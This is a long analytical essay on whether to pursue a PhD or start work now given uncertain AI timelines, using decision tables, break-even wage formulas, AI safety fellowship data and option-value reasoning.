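The multiples in the table apply only to students who graduate, and many don't. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports that 67% of doctoral students who entered engineering and computer science at the University of California between 2009 and 2014 finished within eight years. A larger study by the Council of Graduate Schools (2008) found that only 41% of computer science doctoral students finished within ten years, but those students had entered in the early 1990s.

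Suppose someone needs an average multiple of 1.9, has a 67% chance of finishing, and would gain nothing from an unfinished PhD. Finishing would have to make her about 2.3 times as effective, since 0.67 × 2.3 + 0.33 × 1 is roughly 1.9. This threshold is somewhat too high, because people who leave early give up fewer years of work, and some leave for a job they prefer.

The official median of 5.7 years covers only people who graduated, so it doesn't show how long the others stayed. According to the National Academies report, a student's progress, well-being and chance of finishing depend heavily on her relationship with her supervisor. A student who has met her supervisor and liked how the group works can reasonably expect a better than 67% chance of finishing, though the improvement is probably smaller than she thinks.

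### What the years are supposed to teach

A PhD's payoff also depends on whether it teaches her something she couldn't learn faster at work. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the strongest claim that it does. The post mainly represents the opinions of Adam Gleave, who has a PhD from Berkeley and runs the research non-profit FAR.AI. It recommends PhDs for people who want to become *research leads*, meaning researchers who generate ideas, choose which to pursue and decide how to respond to the results.

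Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, so it is an unattractive goal if transformative AI will probably arrive within that time. If AI takes ten years to arrive, a new research lead would still have about five years to be useful. Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. Someone who wants to be very good at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team, and a PhD is of limited use in communications, operations or project management.

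The argument for graduate study rests largely on feedback. Testing a research idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell right away whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week and hears why it probably won't work gets far more practice than someone who learns only from finished projects. People doing independent research usually lack such a mentor. Engineers at AI companies often have good managers but work on other people's ideas.

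The critic who left the German programme describes slow feedback as one of the main problems with a PhD, because projects last months or years and students often work alone and may see their supervisor only once a week. Gleave disagrees less than it seems, since he thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Two students may meet their supervisors equally often but get different help because only one supervisor knows the topic well. The critic agrees that a great mentor matters more than the kind of institution.

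They disagree more about whether the research will be useful. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* claims that most academic papers have no effect on the world, partly because academics don't hear which problems are urgent inside AI companies. Gleave concedes that although a PhD teaches people to predict whether a project will work, it teaches them very little about whether the result would matter for safety. Students have to learn that elsewhere, for example at workshops or by spending time with safety researchers.

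Neither post offers data on how PhD students turn out compared with similar people who took jobs. Gleave observes that most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs. The critic points out that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. These observations are compatible, but they don't show what a PhD adds, because people who become research leads were probably unusually able before they decided whether to enroll.

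### Will the skill keep its value?

AI could also make graduate training less valuable before it transforms anything else. In *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, Fore (2026) reports that Jad Tarifi, the founder of an AI company, thinks young people are throwing away years of their lives by pursuing a PhD.

In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews gives more careful advice to students already enrolled in a PhD. Andrews considers three cases. AI might become better than people at every intellectual task, it might become excellent at what it already does fairly well, or it might stop improving soon, which Andrews finds implausible.

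If AI becomes better than people at everything, no skill a student acquires now will earn much. Andrews concludes that this case shouldn't greatly affect which skills students choose. In a decision table, a column can't change the ranking if every row has the same payoff. As Andrews says, this reasoning applies only to people who have decided to stay in research. Someone choosing between a PhD and a job has to include the column, because its payoffs differ. The person with the job would have earned a salary or done useful work before AI overtook her, while the student would have spent those years acquiring a skill that had lost its value.

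In the middle case, people would earn the most from scarce skills that AI lacks. Andrews thinks current models are good at coding, writing and proofs, and poor at judgement and at choosing problems. If that continues, good taste in research problems becomes more valuable. Employers in Teichman's interviews likewise expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with research taste, which they already found the hardest skill to cultivate.

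That would favor the kind of PhD Gleave recommends over one spent implementing a supervisor's ideas. It would also weaken the case for an entry-level technical job, because employers expect to automate that work. But employers' expectations are a weak basis for a six-year plan. They were guessing about the next few years, and when a reader asked how well MATS's previous hiring report had held up, the team replied that it hadn't formally checked. AI may also become good at choosing problems before 2033.

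### Do employers ask for a PhD?

For most jobs in AI safety, graduate study doesn't beat starting work now. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey thought that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship to be hired, except in technical AI research. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently, and that candidates could demonstrate this with either years of experience or a few impressive projects.

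Teichman found that the best evidence in a research candidate's favour was having worked directly with someone the employer trusted, which outweighed credentials, interviews and even publications. Organisations have few senior people to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire wastes scarce supervision. A typical academic reference helps little, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. A PhD supervised by a respected safety researcher therefore gives a student a reference that employers trust, which a PhD from an equally prestigious group elsewhere may not.

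The degree itself matters more in other careers. Professors need one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for junior AI safety researchers, argues that government agencies care much more about credentials than small start-ups do, because agencies often can't judge technical ability themselves. Lawsen observed that for people considering these careers, starting work now leads to a different career rather than the same one six years sooner. That career may be much better or much worse for reasons unrelated to AI timelines.

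That argument applies to fewer people than one might think. According to the Computing Research Association, 61% of new US computing PhDs with known jobs went into industry in 2025. Some industrial research posts are hard to get without a doctorate, but many of these graduates joined companies that also hire people without one.

### Is the job actually on offer?

"Start now" belongs in the decision table only for someone who can get a job. The critic of PhDs accepts that a doctorate may be the best choice for people who have tried and failed to join a safety organisation. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* mainly addresses people in this position, who have finished a short research programme and have no firm plans. Their alternative is often independent research funded by short grants. A PhD offers about as much freedom, with more stability, a supervisor and colleagues, and it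 can also solve a visa problem.

PhD places are hard to get too. The University of Washington admitted 150 of about 3,000 applicants to its computer science PhD in 2022–2023, according to the National Academies report. In the CRA figures for 2025, responding departments accepted about one in eight applications, though one person can send many. A good application takes a few days to a few weeks of work.

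Fellowships are a much shorter way to gain research experience. MATS places fellows with experienced mentors, and its 2026 summer programme ran for twelve weeks. Even if advanced AI leaves someone only three useful years, twelve weeks of training needs to raise her later output by just 8% to be worth the time, compared with 200% for a two-year master's.

AI safety fellowships are hard to get into. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for one summer programme, which made about 120 offers (5%). Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Even so, these fellowships together expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the organisations that might hire them were short of supervisors. MATS Research has since moved to three cohorts a year, which will give more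 people a chance to take part but also add to the number looking for jobs.

About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety, but the programme selects one applicant in twenty, so its alumni would probably be successful even if it taught them nothing. In a 2025 alumni survey, respondents most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people) and strengthening their résumé (30), followed by professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The survey was voluntary, so it probably overrepresents alumni who did well.

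A fellowship and a PhD also aren't mutually exclusive. A reader who disagreed with *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* said that a PhD is the easiest way for someone without a doctorate to get research funding, and that students can attend fellowships along the way. In the MATS cohorts before summer 2026, between 20% and 28% of applicants reported doctoral-level education. "PhD with a fellowship in the second summer" may deserve its own row in the decision table.

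### What fits into a cell

A student can put much of this into a decision table. She can enter numbers for her chance of admission, her chance of finishing and the amount of research she would do before graduating, even if she has to guess them. If a career requires the degree, she can give that career its own row.

The supervisor is harder to include in the table, although Gleave and the critic both think the choice of supervisor can determine whether a PhD succeeds. A single "PhD" row averages over good and bad supervisors and may describe neither. Gleave and colleagues note that the best option on one path is usually far better than the median option on another, and that a job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. So the rows should be actual offers where possible. Before she has any offers, the student can use separate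 rows for "PhD with a strong supervisor who cares about safety" and "any PhD that admits me". After that, visiting the group and talking to current students will probably improve the table more than refining the probabilities would.

Mental health is hard to account for in a table of impact. The critic found a PhD harmful and cites studies suggesting that it often is. Gleave had a great experience but agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, and suspects that independent researchers may be no better off. A person could reduce the PhD's payoff to allow for lost productivity, but that would count her unhappiness only when it slowed her work. If she thinks a path would make her ill, she has a good reason to remove that row, whatever its expected value.

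Most tables also leave out what would happen if she turned an offer down. The critic observes that a PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in AI safety, while a safety organisation would hire someone else who cares about it. Suppose the runner-up for the job would do 80% as well as she would. Each year she spends in the job then adds only 0.2 of a year's work. If she would do half as much safety research during a PhD as in the job, and the person she displaced would have done none, each year of study adds 0.5. On these numbers, a year of study adds more than a year of work, whereas every calculation of delay assumes the opposite.

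The correction is easy to overdo, because if she turns the job down, the runner-up who takes it will leave some other post or project, which may also have been in AI safety. She can't trace this chain of replacements to its end, but she can ask the employer how long the post has been open and how close the next candidate came. An organisation that has spent months failing to fill a job would lose much more than 0.2 of a year's work each year if she went back to school.

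## What if the aim is income and security?

For someone who mainly wants a good income, the payoffs in the table are sums of money. Suppose a graduate can either start a job at $60,000 a year or do a five-year PhD on a stipend of $24,000 a year and then earn $90,000 a year. Suppose also, for now, that wages stop when AI arrives.

| | AI arrives after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
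| Start now | $180,000 | $600,000 | $1,800,000 |
| PhD first | $72,000 | $570,000 | $2,370,000 |

If the three dates are equally likely, the PhD has the higher expected earnings, $1,004,000 against $860,000. But the table leaves out interest, and three dates only crudely approximate a whole distribution. A formula can include both interest and the full distribution.

### How big a raise does a degree have to bring?

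Let *w* be the yearly wage without the degree and *W* the yearly wage with it. At an interest rate *r*, a dollar earned *t* years from now is worth e^(−*rt*) today. If AI ends wages at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that she is still earning after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two gives the dollar's expected present value, e^(−*kt*), where *k* = *r* + λ, so the risk from AI has the same effect as raising the interest rate by λ.

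Adding up all future years, starting now is worth *w*/*k*. If she studies for *d* years on a stipend that is a share *s* of the wage she gives up, the stipend is worth *sw*(1 − e^(−*kd*))/*k* and her later wages are worth *W*e^(−*kd*)/*k*. The two options are equal when

*W*/*w* = e^(*kd*) − *s*(e^(*kd*) − 1).

The required raise is thus (1 − *s*)(e^(*kd*) − 1). For a five-year PhD with *s* = 0.4 and *r* = 3%, the raise is about 10% if AI poses no risk to wages and about 55% if λ is 10%. A λ of 10% means a 39% chance that wages end within five years and a 50% chance that they end within seven. Tuition fees make *s* negative, as in the last column below.

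| λ | Five-year PhD, stipend 40% of the wage | Two-year master's, no stipend or fees | Two-year master's, fees half of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 5% | 30% | 17% | 26% |
| 10% | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| 20% | 129% | 58% | 88% |

The graduate's PhD would raise her pay by 50%, so it is worth doing at a 5% risk but falls just short at 10%. The formula assumes that her career would otherwise go on forever. Limiting it to forty years raises the first figure in the table from 10% to 15% but hardly changes the 55% figure, because at that level of risk little of her expected pay would come after forty years.

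Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI within five years implies a λ of about 4.5%, so the PhD would have to raise pay by 27%. The low end of the November forecasts, extended to five years, implies a λ of about 22.5% and a required raise of around 155%, which almost no degree brings. But these forecasts are about what AI can do or how much it changes the world, and wages may continue after those thresholds are reached.

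### Do wages end when AI arrives?

The formula still works if everyone has the same income after arrival, whatever they studied, because that income adds the same amount to both rows and cancels out. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* lists dividends, government welfare and charity as ways people might live once their wages had collapsed. Welfare payments would probably cancel, but dividends might not, since someone who started work five years earlier has had more time to save. So λ is best understood as the yearly chance that the degree stops affecting her income.

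Wages could also rise before they fall. Todd argues in 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* that partial automation often raises pay and employment, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. When cash machines arrived, the number of clerks in an American bank branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of clerks grew for two decades. Clerk employment fell later, when online banking automated much more of the job.

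Todd thinks the same might happen to human labour as a whole, and illustrates this with a model from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). In one run, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Average wages rise tenfold until about 2037 and then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely.

Suppose the graduate's wage follows the first path, growing evenly until it disappears after eleven years, and her stipend grows with it. The PhD then needs to raise her pay by 18%. If her wage instead stayed flat for eleven years before disappearing, the PhD would need to raise her pay by 59%. The required raise is smaller when her wage grows because she studies during the worst-paid years and so gives up less income.

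If wages grow at a yearly rate *g*, *k* becomes *r* + λ − *g*. If *g* is larger than λ, AI makes study easier to justify. Faster economic growth would probably raise interest rates too, which would push *k* back up.

A tenfold raise is a poor basis for a plan, however. Epoch AI warned against treating the model's results as precise predictions. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also assumes by default that workers move without friction from automated tasks to the ones that remain. That may be tolerable when estimating an economy-wide average, but a translator would need time to retrain as an electrician. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation should raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But in the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers who complement AI earn steadily more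 as it improves, while the wages of workers it can replace fall along with the price of AI.

### A degree that protects the wage

A degree can move someone from the second group to the first, or the other way. Let *k*₀ include the risk to her wage without the degree and *k*₁ the risk with it, and suppose she faces the second risk from the day she enrols. The break-even condition becomes

*W*/*w* = (*k*₁/*k*₀)e^(*k*₁*d*) − *s*(e^(*k*₁*d*) − 1).

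| Yearly risk without the degree | Yearly risk with it | Pay needed after the five-year PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 55% higher |
| 10% | 8% | 17% higher |
| 10% | 5% | 28% lower |
| 5% | 10% | 175% higher |

In the third row, the threat from AI becomes a reason to study, since she would be better off even after a pay cut. The real effect is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because a person who loses one occupation can usually find another at lower pay. Still, reducing the chance of that loss by a few percentage points matters more than most differences in salary.

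Todd calls eight years of medical school "a much riskier proposition today", but also notes that doctors control their own certification and could lobby to block AI from their work. With eight unpaid years and a 10% risk in both rows, a doctor would need to earn 183% more than she would have without the training to break even. If the licence cut her risk to 5%, she would need only 17% more. The Practice's *Value to a Degree* (2026) reports median earnings of $70,000 for people who stop at a bachelor's degree in health and medicine and more than $150,000 for those who study further. That gap of at least 114% is enough in the second case but may not be in the first, so the decision depends on how much the licence protects her, which nobody knows.

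An occupation isn't a good choice just because it resists automation. Todd thinks plumbing will resist it for longer than much office work, but advises most people against retraining as plumbers because manual wages start lower. If an office worker's pay starts at $100,000 and falls by 3% a year, while a plumber's starts at $60,000 and grows by 3%, the plumber's wage overtakes the office worker's after about eight and a half years. The plumber's total earnings take seventeen years to catch up, before counting the apprenticeship. The argument is weaker for someone whose office job could disappear altogether.

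### What graduates earn now

In 2024, median pay was 98% higher for people with master's degrees than for people who stopped at high school, and 145% higher for people with doctorates, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Advisor Perspectives' *College Graduates Are Down But Not Out in the Job Market* (2026). People with doctorates therefore earned about 24% more than people with master's degrees. That is enough to justify the five-year PhD financially if AI is no threat to wages, but not if λ is 5%. The two groups also differ in ability and field, so the doctorate itself may add more or less than 24%.

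The stipend has to be compared with a realistic wage. Michigan Future's *Recent college graduates are doing just fine* (2026) gives median earnings of $70,770 in 2024 for people aged 25 to 34 with at least a bachelor's degree. A stipend of about $28,000 is 40% of that. The median for people aged 25 to 54 with a computer science degree is $116,000. For someone who could earn that much, the same stipend is 24% of the wage, and at a λ of 10% the required raise rises from 55% to 69%.

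AI may already have made schooling slightly less valuable. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compared American occupations with high and low exposure to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT. In exposed occupations, an extra year of schooling used to go with about 7.5% higher pay (7.5 log points), but that premium fell by 0.55 points relative to less exposed occupations. A year of experience became worth 0.26 points more for people three years into their careers and 0.12 points less for people twenty-five years in. This fits the idea that AI cheaply supplies textbook knowledge but not the judgement people learn on the job.

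At the old rate, five years of schooling would raise pay by about 45%, which justifies the PhD as long as λ is below 8.3%. At the new rate, they would raise it by about 42%, and the limit is 7.5%. That difference matters little to someone who isn't sure whether λ is 5% or 20%. The calculation also overstates the case for the PhD, because it leaves out the raises she would have earned from five years of experience.

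The overall college wage premium has fallen too. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín report that it fell about 8% between 2022 and 2026 and link roughly 28% of the drop to AI exposure, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). The post adds that AI probably isn't driving the change.

### If the first job is hard to get

The wage in the "start now" row has to be one she can get. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that, by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off, and base pay hardly changed.

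Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found nearly the reverse. Moving from low to high exposure was associated with 4.9% lower wages and no detectable change in employment. The studies probably disagree partly because this employment figure covers workers of all ages. Starting wages fell more, by 10.8%, so both studies suggest that newcomers have suffered most.

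Neither shows that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT and that it shrinks when they control for education. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames weak hiring across all industries. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that CBS News covered blames remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners.

A weak job market makes study cheaper. Suppose the graduate has only an even chance of the $60,000 job and would otherwise take one that pays $40,000, so her expected pay is $50,000. Her stipend is now 48% of the wage she gives up, and at a λ of 10% the PhD has to raise her pay by 48%. It would raise it by 80%, from $50,000 to $90,000, so the PhD now comes out ahead. But this assumes that she would stay $10,000 behind for her whole career, and that the $90,000 job will still exist when she finishes. The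 cause of the weak market matters more to her than the 19%, because the market may well have recovered by the time she finishes if the cause is remote work or a hiring slump, but may be worse if the cause is AI.

### Why turn down the higher expected income?

In the table at the start of this section, the PhD's expected earnings are $144,000 higher than the job's, but it has a one in three chance of paying only $72,000. Someone with no other money could reasonably turn it down, because the food and rent covered by the first $100,000 matter more than the nicer house they could buy with $2.37 million instead of $1.8 million.

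Economists capture this by replacing each sum of money with its *utility*, a measure of how much good it does her, before taking the expected value. A common choice is the logarithm, which makes every doubling of income worth the same. They then calculate the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum she would find as good as the gamble. With logarithmic utility, it is $579,000 for the job and $460,000 for the PhD, so she should take the job. If she had another $500,000 from family or savings, the PhD would be slightly better, at $1,207,000 against $1,198,000. Two people with the same offers and AI timelines can therefore choose differently because one is wealthier.

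Risk aversion also makes the case for studying first much weaker in the two-by-two example. Suppose each payoff is in tens of thousands of dollars a year, and her family gives her another $30,000 a year whatever happens. If she cares only about expected income, studying first is better unless the chance that AI comes soon is above 91%. With logarithmic utility, that threshold falls to 71%. If she is more cautious still, so that halving her income would hurt four times as much as doubling it would help, it falls to 29%. Studying is then barely better at Kokotajlo's 28% from early 2026, and starting now is better at 35%, the low end of the November forecasts. She is still weighing every scenario by its probability, unlike someone who uses a worst-case rule.

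Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, applies this last degree of caution to a whole labour market. In the model, young people choose among fourteen paths, including no training at all, and work in the next period. For each path, AI shifts the demand for workers by an uncertain amount. Palazzo takes the expected shift from changes in official employment projections between 2021 and 2024, and the uncertainty from the gap between the share of tasks AI could do and the share it already does. People then judge a path by its expected log wage minus a penalty for risk:

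certainty equivalent = expected log wage − (ρ/2) × variance,

where ρ, the degree of risk aversion, is 2.

Architecture is the most uncertain path. Its employment share falls by 4% even though AI is expected to raise demand for architects, or by 7% if the penalty for risk is larger. Because fewer people train for it, those who do can expect higher pay. People also crowd into the safer paths, which holds down wages there. Expected wages on every path stay within 6% of their 2022 level.

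That narrow range isn't very reassuring, because Palazzo scaled the uncertainty so that the average penalty would be 10%, and the 4% depends on that choice. A large gap between what AI could do and what it does may also reflect slow adoption more than uncertainty. The model also leaves out the two things that drive the formula above, since it assumes that training takes one period on every path and that AI never ends a wage. It is still useful for showing how other people's choices affect pay. If many students avoid a field because AI makes it risky, someone with savings and a taste for it may find it better paid than she expected.

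### What students are doing

Many students have considered changing their field of study because of AI. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* describes an October 2025 survey of 3,801 American students, in which 16% said they had already done so. Among those working towards a bachelor's degree, 42% had given the idea at least a fair amount of thought. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, so the exact percentages may be off.

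Students don't seem to be changing fields in the way Palazzo's model predicts. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 70% of surveyed technology students had considered changing majors, as had 71% of those in vocational fields, which should include some of the safer choices. Younger students may be less worried. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 79% of high-school students said generative AI had no influence on whether they chose to study computing.

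Students who avoid subjects exposed to AI may be making a mistake. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) examined graduates' LinkedIn profiles and found that, after ChatGPT appeared, those whose courses had covered more of the tasks AI can do got jobs faster. Their training also offset part of the salary penalty in highly exposed occupations. This is a correlation, but one would expect the opposite if AI had simply made those skills worthless.

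There is much less evidence that AI makes people leave education altogether. A third of students surveyed for Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) had recently considered withdrawing, mostly because of stress, mental health and cost. About one in seven bachelor's students said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason they had enrolled. For a few students, AI has made leaving very attractive by raising the wage they could earn instead of studying. Fore reports that a computer science PhD student at the University of Chicago with no professional experience dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. Few degrees could raise a salary like that by enough to make up for the earnings lost while studying.

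## What if the plan can be changed later?

The doctoral student who left Chicago for ByteDance chose a PhD and then changed course. None of the tables so far allow for that, because in each a person picks a row at the start and follows it whatever happens. But 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* warns readers that their plan is "almost certainly going to change", and that people who fixate on one path may fail to leave it when their situation changes.

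A *decision tree* includes later choices by showing choices and events in the order they happen. The policy student chooses work or study, learns something about when AI will arrive, and then decides whether to carry on or switch. She solves the tree starting from the end. For each piece of news she might get, she finds the best final choice and replaces that final decision with the choice's payoff. She then works backward, one step at a time, to the decision she faces now.

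### What is it worth to know the date?

In the simplest tree, she learns the arrival date before choosing anything. In the two-by-two example, she would then start now if AI comes soon (a payoff of 5) and study first if it comes later (a payoff of 50). At even odds, her expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 27.5. Without the information, her best option is to study first, which has an expected payoff of 25. The difference of 2.5 is the *value of perfect information*, the most she should give up to learn the date.

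If the probability of early arrival is 90%, her expected payoff is 5 if she studies first and 9.5 if she chooses with the information. The information is therefore worth 4.5 and would nearly double her expected payoff. Its value peaks at the break-even probability of 91% and then falls. At 99% it is worth only about 0.5, because she would start now anyway and would almost certainly be right.

No forecaster is perfect. Suppose she could consult one who is right 80% of the time, whichever scenario is true. If she starts at even odds, a forecast of "soon" raises her probability to 80%, still below the 91% at which her choice would change. She would study first regardless of the forecast, so it is worth nothing to her. If she starts at 90%, a forecast of "soon" raises her probability to 97% and changes her choice, so the forecaster is worth 2.6. Doctors follow a similar rule when they don't order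 a test whose result wouldn't change the treatment.

### Switching after the news

Now suppose she has to choose first but later gets a reliable signal about when advanced AI will arrive. If she is studying and learns that AI will come soon, she can leave for a job and earn 3 instead of 0. If she is working and learns that AI will come later, she can go back to study and earn 35 instead of 2. These payoffs are invented, like the freshman's.

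At even odds, studying first is now worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 50 = 26.5, and starting now is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 35 = 20. The gap falls from 21.5 to 6.5. Knowing the date in advance is also worth less, 1 instead of 2.5, because she can partly correct a wrong first choice.

The break-even probability falls only slightly, from 91% to 88%. Being able to switch reduces the loss from either mistake, and the break-even probability depends on the ratio of the two losses. It changes much more if she can switch in only one direction, or if she loses little by returning to study.

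| Possible switches | Loss from studying if AI comes soon | Loss from starting now if AI comes later | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 48 | 91% |
| Study to work only | 2 | 48 | 96% |
| Both, late switch earns 35 | 2 | 15 | 88% |
| Both, late switch earns 45 | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| Work to study only, late switch earns 35 | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Work to study only, late switch earns 45 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

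Without leverage or risk aversion, none of the forecasts considered earlier changed the answer in the two-by-two example, but one of them can if the student is able to switch later. At 82.5%, the high end of the November forecasts extended to five years, studying first is better, 11.2 to 10.3, if the late switch earns 35, and starting now is better, 12.0 to 11.2, if it earns 45. The student therefore needs to know how easily she could go back to school.

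### Which switches are realistic?

In a reply to a comment on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen mentioned two opposing asymmetries and wasn't sure which mattered more.

Leaving a PhD is easier than entering one, which favors enrolling. A student can leave within weeks if she suddenly expects advanced AI to arrive sooner. Someone who decides to apply just after the winter deadlines may have to wait more than a year and a half to start.

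But a person who leaves a PhD may not be able to return. *Should you do a PhD* suggests, with low confidence, that dropouts find it hard to get a second chance. It also says that people can generally wait as long as they want before starting. If both points are right, someone who works first keeps most of her chance to do a PhD later, but someone who enrolls and drops out may not get another.

The freedom to leave is also less useful if a student can't tell when to use it. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says that a doctorate locks people in for three to seven years. Students are allowed to quit, but one whose project takes two years to show results won't know until then whether it is failing, and one whose visa depends on her enrollment may have to leave the country if she quits.

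Lawsen's other asymmetry favors starting now. A person can go back and study if AI turns out to be far off, but if her timelines shorten because AI has arrived, it is too late to switch. Ord goes further in the Forethought essay, arguing that the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when he thinks it will be too late for all but "knee-jerk responses". This is the case in the last two rows of the table, where a student can't usefully switch to work.

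Ord warned policymakers not to use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A student can act on much less than certainty, once her probability crosses a break-even value. The METR report led several forecasters to move their dates sharply in November, while she still had time to respond. Another revision of that size could be enough if her break-even value is 71%, but if it is 91%, she probably won't be that sure until AI has nearly arrived.

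The signal that AI will come late is also less reliable than it seems. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, if January 2029 passes without advanced AI and nothing else has changed, there is still about a 50% chance that it arrives within the next four years. Someone who puts off studying until it's clear that there is time could therefore start too late.

### What economists mean by option value

People often justify a career choice by saying it keeps their options open. Economists have a precise version of this idea for investments. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck stress that firms can't undo most of their investments and are always uncertain about the conditions they will face.

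*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A firm can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now makes an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. Being able to wait therefore adds $86 to the expected profit, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

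This result depends on the firm being unable to get its money back and able to build later. If it couldn't build later, it should build now. It should also build now if the factory costs less than $642, because a year of lost sales would then outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when there is little time to delay or when delaying means giving up a lot, and both are likely if AI comes soon.

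The firm also knows that the news will come within a year. Suppose the year might pass without news, leaving the price just as uncertain. If it did, waiting would have delayed a $300 profit by a year, making it worth $273 today. Waiting is still the better plan if the chance of news is above 24%. A student's decision is harder, because the factory will produce widgets forever and she may have only a few useful years.

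*Real Options*, an overview of this theory, divides an investment's value into what it would earn under a fixed plan and its option value, the extra value of being able to adapt. In the switching example at even odds, starting now has a fixed-plan value of 3.5 and an option value of 16.5, for a total of 20. Studying first has 25 and 1.5, for a total of 26.5. Studying first is therefore the better choice, even though starting now has eleven times as much option value.

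This is easy to get wrong because economists use "option value" for more than one quantity. *Option value an introductory guide* distinguishes two of them. *Quasi-option value* is how much a person gains from being able to decide later, compared with giving up the opportunity for good. *Real option value* is how much better it is to wait than to commit now, so it is negative when committing now is better. In the example, the 16.5 is like a quasi-option value. A friend who tells the student to take the job because it keeps her options open is considering only the 16.5, but the student should decide by comparing 20 with 26.5.

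### Keeping a way back

Some programmes let an admitted student defer for a year. Suppose she spends that year doing nothing towards either path, and this lowers her best payoff from 5 to 4 if AI comes soon and from 50 to 48 if it comes later. At even odds, waiting is worth 26 if a reliable signal comes during the year and 24 if it doesn't. Enrolling now and staying ready to leave is worth 26.5 with the signal and 25 without it. Waiting is worse in both cases because she can learn just as much about AI while she studies.

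A deferral is more useful if she spends the year in the policy job. A reserved place makes it easier to go back to study, which might raise the payoff for the late switch from 35 to 45. The value of starting now would then rise from 20 to 25, close to the 26.5 for studying first. Asking the school about a deferral takes little effort, and she should also ask whether any funding would still be available.

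A leave of absence lets an enrolled student take a job without giving up her place. She may not return, though, perhaps because she has been promoted or no longer wants to be a student. Levin's four-year leave from an unfinished master's is one example of a leave that didn't lead to a return. The payoff for a plan to return should therefore account for the chance that she won't.

Many American PhD programmes award a master's degree to students who leave partway through. If this raised the payoff for leaving early from 3 to 4, the break-even probability would rise from 88% to 94%. Before enrolling, she can find out when students qualify for the master's and what the last few students who left with one did next. Many students leave a PhD unfinished for reasons unrelated to AI.

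### Plans that produce information

Kidd advised people to choose a plan by weighing it against several arrival dates and to revisit the choice often. One commenter replied that the plan a person follows affects how good her later estimates will be. Revisiting a plan every month achieves little if the plan produces no new evidence. Imagining that a date is certain makes this easy to miss, because someone who is certain of the date has nothing more to learn about it.

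Evidence about things other than AI can also be useful. Suppose the late switch earns 45, and the 50 for studying first is an average of 70 with a good supervisor and 30 with a poor one, each equally likely. If she could find out which she would get, she would enroll if the supervisor was good and start work otherwise. At even odds on the arrival date, that information is worth 4.25, compared with only 1 for learning the date, so visiting the research group could be worth more to her than a perfect forecast.

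Applying for jobs is another quick test. Lawsen thought that doing a PhD without first checking whether one could enter a field directly looked much more clearly like a mistake than doing a PhD in general. She would learn something about the "start now" row from a rejection, and more from an offer. Short trials, such as a summer internship or a twelve-week fellowship, take more time but also let her find out whether she likes the work.

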